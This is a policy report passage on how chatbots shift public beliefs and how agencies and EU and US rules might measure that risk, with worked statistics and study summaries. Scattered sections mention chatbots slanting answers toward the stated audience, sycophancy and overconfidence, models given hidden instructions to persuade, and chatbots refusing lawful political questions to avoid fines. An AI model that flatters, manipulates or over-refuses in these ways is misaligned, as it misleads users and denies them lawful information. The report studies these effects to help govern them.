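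A chatbot can use relevant facts to answer the exact argument that a person finds convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the Grok study, gave The Wall Street Journal the example of people who think the World Trade Center must have been blown up because jet fuel can't melt steel. A chatbot can reply that steel doesn't have to melt, since it loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees, and the fires burned that hot for an hour or more. A general article on conspiracy theories might not address that argument.

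Chatbots can also challenge a false assumption in a question. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines on 30 questions built from Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the error in the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which was about a Kyiv monastery that Russia had shelled.

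Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries above the search results. The test had only thirty questions, and its format favored chatbots, because a search engine that returns a list of pages can't reply that the question is mistaken. But a worried person might well type such a question, and a list of pages that match its wording could easily mislead them.

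## How can these effects be identified as governance risks?

An institution can identify these effects by comparing groups to find out whether the AI is more biased than people are, whether its users end up better informed than similar people without it, and whether those users tend to make the same mistakes. Checking answers one at a time will miss most of these effects. European law now requires the largest services to assess their effects on public health and public debate, and American guidance lists many of the same risks, but neither requires all three comparisons.

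### Why a risk register can miss them

Most organizations manage risk with a register, which lists what could go wrong and rates each item. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, defines risk in the usual way, by how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. That definition suits a data leak, which happens at a specific time to specific people, but a chatbot that makes its users slightly overconfident never causes an event that anyone would report.

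Spot checks don't help much. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a manager who reads 20 answers has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes. An answer can also steer people without containing a mistake. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh) gives the example of an official who asks for the best way to reduce traffic in a city. The chatbot could recommend charging drivers because it's efficient, or more public transport because it's fair. Both answers are defensible, but a ministry that keeps getting the first may never discuss the second.

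The biggest obstacle is that nobody can see what people would have believed without the AI. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch gives the example of the tariffs that the US government announced in April 2025. They seemed to follow a simple formula, which several chatbots also gave when people asked them how to fix a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove officials got the formula from a chatbot, since they could have found it elsewhere. Audits of AI news answers have a similar weakness if they don't count the faults in the news people would otherwise have read. Expert opinion can't replace a comparison group, since most researchers surveyed about sycophantic chatbots predicted the wrong effect.

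Shared risks are also hard to see in a single organization's risk register. Suppose 50 regional health agencies each have a 2% chance per year of giving out dangerously wrong vaccine advice. If they rely on different sources, about one agency a year will get it wrong, and the other 49 can help correct it. If they all use the same model, nothing goes wrong in most years, but about once in 50 years they all give the same bad advice at once. Every agency would enter 2% in its register in both cases, so only someone who looks across agencies can see the dependence. NIST calls this kind of dependence "algorithmic monoculture".

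### Measuring the model, its users and the public

All three measurements can use the same test questions. An agency could draw a few hundred from the questions people ask it, and have outside specialists agree on the answers. For some questions the right answer should be "nobody knows", so that the test doesn't reward guessing. The agency should keep the test questions private, or developers may train their models on them.

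To measure how much the chatbot amplifies a bias, the agency asks it the questions several times in different words, and also asks a representative group of people, who answer without help. When the answers are numbers, the agency compares the chatbot's average error with the group's, letting overestimates and underestimates cancel. If people overestimate the rate of a vaccine's side effects by 6 percentage points and the chatbot does so by 9, the chatbot amplifies the bias by 3 points.

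To measure users, the agency assigns people at random to answer with the chatbot or without AI, and asks how sure they are of each answer. It should add a group that uses a search engine, since that is what many people would otherwise do. The results might look like this:

| | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| With the chatbot | 72% | 85% | 13 points |

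This chatbot makes people 12 points more accurate and 7 points more overconfident. The agency should report both figures, because the gain in accuracy is a reason to keep the chatbot and the added overconfidence is a reason to change how it words its answers.

Detecting small effects requires large trials. When about 70% of answers are right, an agency needs roughly 1,300 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy, and about 33,000 for a 1-point difference. A 1-point drop is still worth detecting, because over a million questions it means 10,000 more wrong answers.

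The agency measures the public by comparing the mistakes of pairs of people within each group. Suppose people working alone are each wrong on 30% of the questions and their mistakes are independent, so any two are both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. With the chatbot, each person is wrong on only 20%, but mostly on the questions the chatbot got wrong, and two users are both wrong on 16%. Each person makes fewer mistakes, but if one is wrong, the chance that the next is wrong too has risen from 30% to 80%, which makes asking a neighbor a much worse way to catch a mistake.

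In this example, the correlation between users' errors is 0.75. The agency can put this number into the formula in "What do AI answers do to public opinion as a whole?" to see how much the correlation limits a crowd's accuracy. Both groups answer the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the difference between the groups.

The agency has to repeat these tests whenever it changes models, since leading models differ more than tenfold in how often they guess. The results also suggest which remedy to try.

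| Problem | Possible remedy | Section that reports the test |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Turn the user's statement into a neutral question | "Does an agreeable AI entrench what people already believe?" |
| Unearned confidence | Match the wording to the model's internal confidence | "Why do models sound surer than they should, and does the confidence spread?" |
| Uncritical users | Reward right answers and give feedback | "Why do people defer to an AI answer, and when is it reasonable?" |
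| Deference to repeated claims | Train the model to give repetition less weight | "Do models themselves defer to sources that sound authoritative?" |

### A million health questions

Suppose a million people each put one question to a national health agency in a year, and an AI assistant answers 30% of them. Of its answers, 5% are wrong, and 90% of the people who get a wrong answer don't check it. The number of people misinformed is

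1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 13,500.

This isn't yet the effect of the AI, because without the assistant the same 300,000 people would have used a search engine, and some would still have come away with a wrong answer. Suppose 75% of those who got a wrong answer wouldn't have checked it. That is a slightly smaller share than with the assistant, because a page of search results shows people other sources.

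| Wrong answers from search | People misinformed by search | Net effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,500 | 9,000 more misinformed |
| 4% | 9,000 | 4,500 more |
| 6% | 13,500 | No difference |
| 8% | 18,000 | 4,500 fewer |

The assistant's error rate is the same in every row, so an agency that measures only that rate can't tell whether the assistant is misinforming or helping the public. Some of the 300,000 might instead have phoned a nurse or not asked anyone, and the agency should survey them to find out.

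The error rate is also an estimate. If specialists mark a random sample of 400 answers and find that 5% are wrong, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 2.9% to 7.1%. The assistant would then have misinformed between 7,700 and 19,300 people. Even if the agency knew that search would have misinformed 9,000 people, it couldn't tell whether the assistant had misinformed 10,300 more or 1,300 fewer. Marking 4,000 answers would narrow the range to between 11,700 and 15,300, enough to show that the assistant had misinformed more people than search would have.

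The assistant can cause a serious problem even when its net effect is zero. Search might misinform 13,500 people about thousands of different subjects, while the assistant tells the same number of people the same wrong dose of a children's medicine. The dosing error could send many children to emergency rooms. It is also easier to fix, because the agency can correct one answer and, if it has contact details, warn the people who received it.

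### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to requiring an assessment of this kind. Article 34 requires providers of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public health. Article 35 requires providers to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

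The European Commission applied these rules to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 by classifying it as a very large search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function. OpenAI does not have to comply with the rules until January 2027.

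The Commission has also not settled whether the rules cover answers that ChatGPT gives from its training, without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to assess too. Someone asking about a medicine may not notice whether the chatbot has searched, so excluding answers given without a search would make little sense to users.

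Google Search has had these duties since 2023. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using the act's data access rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers will also be able to request data about ChatGPT. Data access may prove the most useful part of the act, because outsiders could look for mistakes that several services share, whereas Article 34 requires each provider to assess only its own service.

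Providers also have much freedom in how they measure harm. Article 34 doesn't require them to estimate what users would have believed without the service. A provider could report a thousand wrong answers without checking whether users would have gotten two thousand from other sources. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) add advice on reducing risks, but only for elections.

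Critics have found the assessments by social media and search companies disappointing. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Reich and Calabrese (2025) argue that the first round ignored the real threats to democracy. The DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* gives a sobering account of recent elections in Romania, Germany and Poland under a system that relies on platforms to assess themselves.

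Liberties and European Partnership for Democracy's *From First to Second Iteration* examines whether companies treat risks as structural (caused by how a service works) or as misuse by bad actors. Amplification is usually structural. A chatbot can make people overconfident even when no one misuses it, so a company that looks only for propagandists will miss this risk.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals directly with automation bias. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but usually not general chatbots that answer the public's questions.

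Article 14 doesn't apply yet, even to those systems. According to the law firm Cooley, amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards weren't ready. Cooley gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The amendments also softened the duty to ensure staff understand AI. When Article 14 does take effect, it will require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it won't require anyone to test how many errors they catch.

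Chatbots launched since 2 August 2026 must tell users that they are dealing with AI, but this disclosure may do little to reduce deference. When people in the experiments described earlier thought the source was an AI, they found advice about their quarrels just as persuasive and followed a network's judgements of faces more often.

The *Code of Practice* (2025) covers the most powerful general-purpose AI models, including their risks to society. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks, including "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This definition fits a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against basic income, but not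 one that sounds overconfident with every user, because nobody has planned that effect or chosen a target.

The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) wants the list of risks to name concrete threats to elections, such as personalized political advertisements and fake messages that discourage people from voting. These are real gaps, but both involve deliberate campaigns, so adding them would still leave out unintended amplification.

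Companies that sign must look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions false content and discriminatory bias. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company could argue that overconfidence doesn't qualify, since older and smaller models have the same fault, often more severely.

### The American profile

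NIST's generative AI profile describes these effects more fully than the European texts do. Its 12 risks include confidently stated errors, automation bias and overly similar outputs, and it notes that people can trust AI too little as well as too much. A footnote defines harm as making a situation worse and says the profile highlights cases in which biased AI leaves someone worse off than they would have been without AI.

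But none of the 12 definitions mentions sycophancy. The suggested actions mostly concern governance, the origin of content, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents. An organization could do well on all four without learning what its users believe after months of using the product. The profile is also voluntary.

The profile's future is also uncertain because NIST is revising the framework it supplements, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, among other subjects. The profile also refers to misinformation, so an organization that relies on it should write its own definition of the risk and keep its own records.

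### Can a human reviewer catch the bias?

Many rules rely on a person to correct the AI's mistakes. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes an experiment that tested this safeguard. More than 500 people chose the best candidates for one of 16 occupations. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was either unbiased or favored candidates because of their race.

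Without AI, participants chose mostly white candidates 49.3% of the time. When the AI favored white candidates for high-status jobs, that share rose to 90.4%. When the AI went against the stereotype and favored non-white candidates, participants chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7% of the time. They followed the bias about equally often in both directions, which suggests they were deferring to the AI and not just using it to justify existing prejudices.

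The experiment used a simulated system, so the figures may differ in a real personnel department, but it shows why reviewing decisions one by one can miss discrimination. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing the one the AI recommends isn't a mistake, and a reviewer can honestly defend it. The discrimination appears only over many decisions. If someone had a 50% chance of picking mostly white candidates in each decision, they would do so in at least nine of ten decisions only about 1% of the time. An auditor who finds that pattern in ten decisions therefore has good evidence of bias.

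In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, payment and feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, but people still accepted most of it. An institution should therefore measure how many AI errors its reviewers catch before relying on review as a safeguard. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, 4% of its outputs will still be wrong after review. The institution could measure the catch rate by adding known mistakes to the material being reviewed, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners.

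The law may not cover unintended harm. Wilson and Caliskan point out that a 2025 Texas law makes companies liable for AI discrimination only if they meant to discriminate. They want legislation to cover unintended effects, and governments and companies to spend more on methods for assessing AI's impact.

### Officials who consult chatbots

An official who asks a chatbot for ideas is often the only person who sees its answer. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used a chatbot for one or two hours a day to structure ideas. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in an official capacity. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, but the government rejected broader requests as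 "vexatious".

AlgorithmWatch therefore wrote prompts like those officials might use, and varied details such as the minister's name. In one example, the prompt named a politician from either the centre-left SPD or the centre-right CDU as the audience. Changing the politician reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the "evidence most strongly supports", although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other changes of this kind did not have this effect, and the tests were too small to show how common the problem is. But official guidance often advises people to tell a chatbot whom a document is for, so some officials may be slanting the answers they get without realizing it.

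Helming and Marsh wrote AlgorithmWatch's guidelines for such users in June 2026. Officials should treat each answer as a first draft and show how they challenged or accepted it. One named person is responsible for the work, another checks a short record of how the chatbot influenced it, and the team periodically reviews past records together. The guidelines also include simple checks:

- Change the stated audience or concern, and see whether the recommendation changes.
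- Give the chatbot the same argument with a different source or none, and see whether its assessment changes.
- When colleagues get similar answers, treat this as a sign of shared influence and not as independent agreement.

The most useful idea comes from an example in the guidelines, in which an official working on a traffic problem writes down the interested groups and the trade-offs before opening a chatbot. The official then labels anything added after using it. This provides a baseline without AI for that piece of work and takes almost no effort.

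The example is less convincing when the officials consider checking a doubtful claim with several chatbots, since these may all make the same mistake. They also send the important claims to the department's analysts, which is a better check. The guidelines don't report any test of whether the full procedure improves decisions, and busy officials could fill in the record without thinking much harder. A department could test this by giving some teams the procedure and others ordinary advice, then asking outside experts to compare their briefings without knowing which team wrote which.

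### Can AI help to find these risks?

AI can run many of these tests cheaply, but it seems to be a poor judge of which safety work deserves attention. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only their strongly held judgements. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with these researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

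With only 92 pairs, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. Research proposals aren't risk assessments, and disagreeing with experts isn't always a mistake, but this result gives an agency no reason to let a model decide which risks to put in its register.

Models seem to do better when they can measure their success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could reduce ten kinds of failure that researchers already had tests for, including sycophancy. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that many tasks in managing AI risk don't provide such feedback.

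People should decide which effects to look for and what to compare them with. A model can then write thousands of versions of each question, vary the audience or the source, and flag answers that change. The agency should have people check a sample of the model's work, because the model may miss mistakes that it shares with the system it is testing.

### Would this threaten free expression?

Some people worry that a government that regulates influence on opinion will end up regulating opinion, and the Digital Services Act gives them some reason to. Officials could use a phrase like "negative effects on civic discourse" against almost any argument they dislike, and the act also addresses misleading content that is legal. A company that risks a large fine may find it safer to have its chatbot refuse political questions than to defend its answers. People would then lose access to lawful information,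 perhaps without knowing it.

Official answers can also be wrong. Until April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not recommend that healthy people wear masks in public to protect against Covid-19. If the agency had graded chatbots against its guidance in March, it would have marked down answers recommending masks, which it endorsed a few weeks later.

One reply to this objection is that the act also protects expression. Article 34 lists freedom of expression and information, including media diversity, among the rights that providers must consider, so a provider has to assess the risk that its chatbot refuses too many lawful questions. This only partly answers the objection, because providers weigh the risks themselves, and a refusal attracts less attention than a scandalous answer.

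Another reply is that companies already influence what people can read and say. If a chatbot will write an argument for one side of a debate but not the other, its developer has restricted political expression without any law. Independent tests could reveal this, and publishing the results would let users choose a different product without requiring anyone to remove an opinion.

The objection is convincing against any rule that treats a change in people's opinions as harmful in itself, because no regulator can say what the average opinion about strikes ought to be. It is much weaker against a duty to publish error rates on settled questions of fact, or to disclose that a chatbot has instructions to persuade. For disputed questions, a fair test would check whether the chatbot describes the disagreement accurately and gives the same account to supporters of different parties. On masks, the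 test would accept "the evidence is still uncertain" as a right answer, and specialists outside the government would grade the answers.
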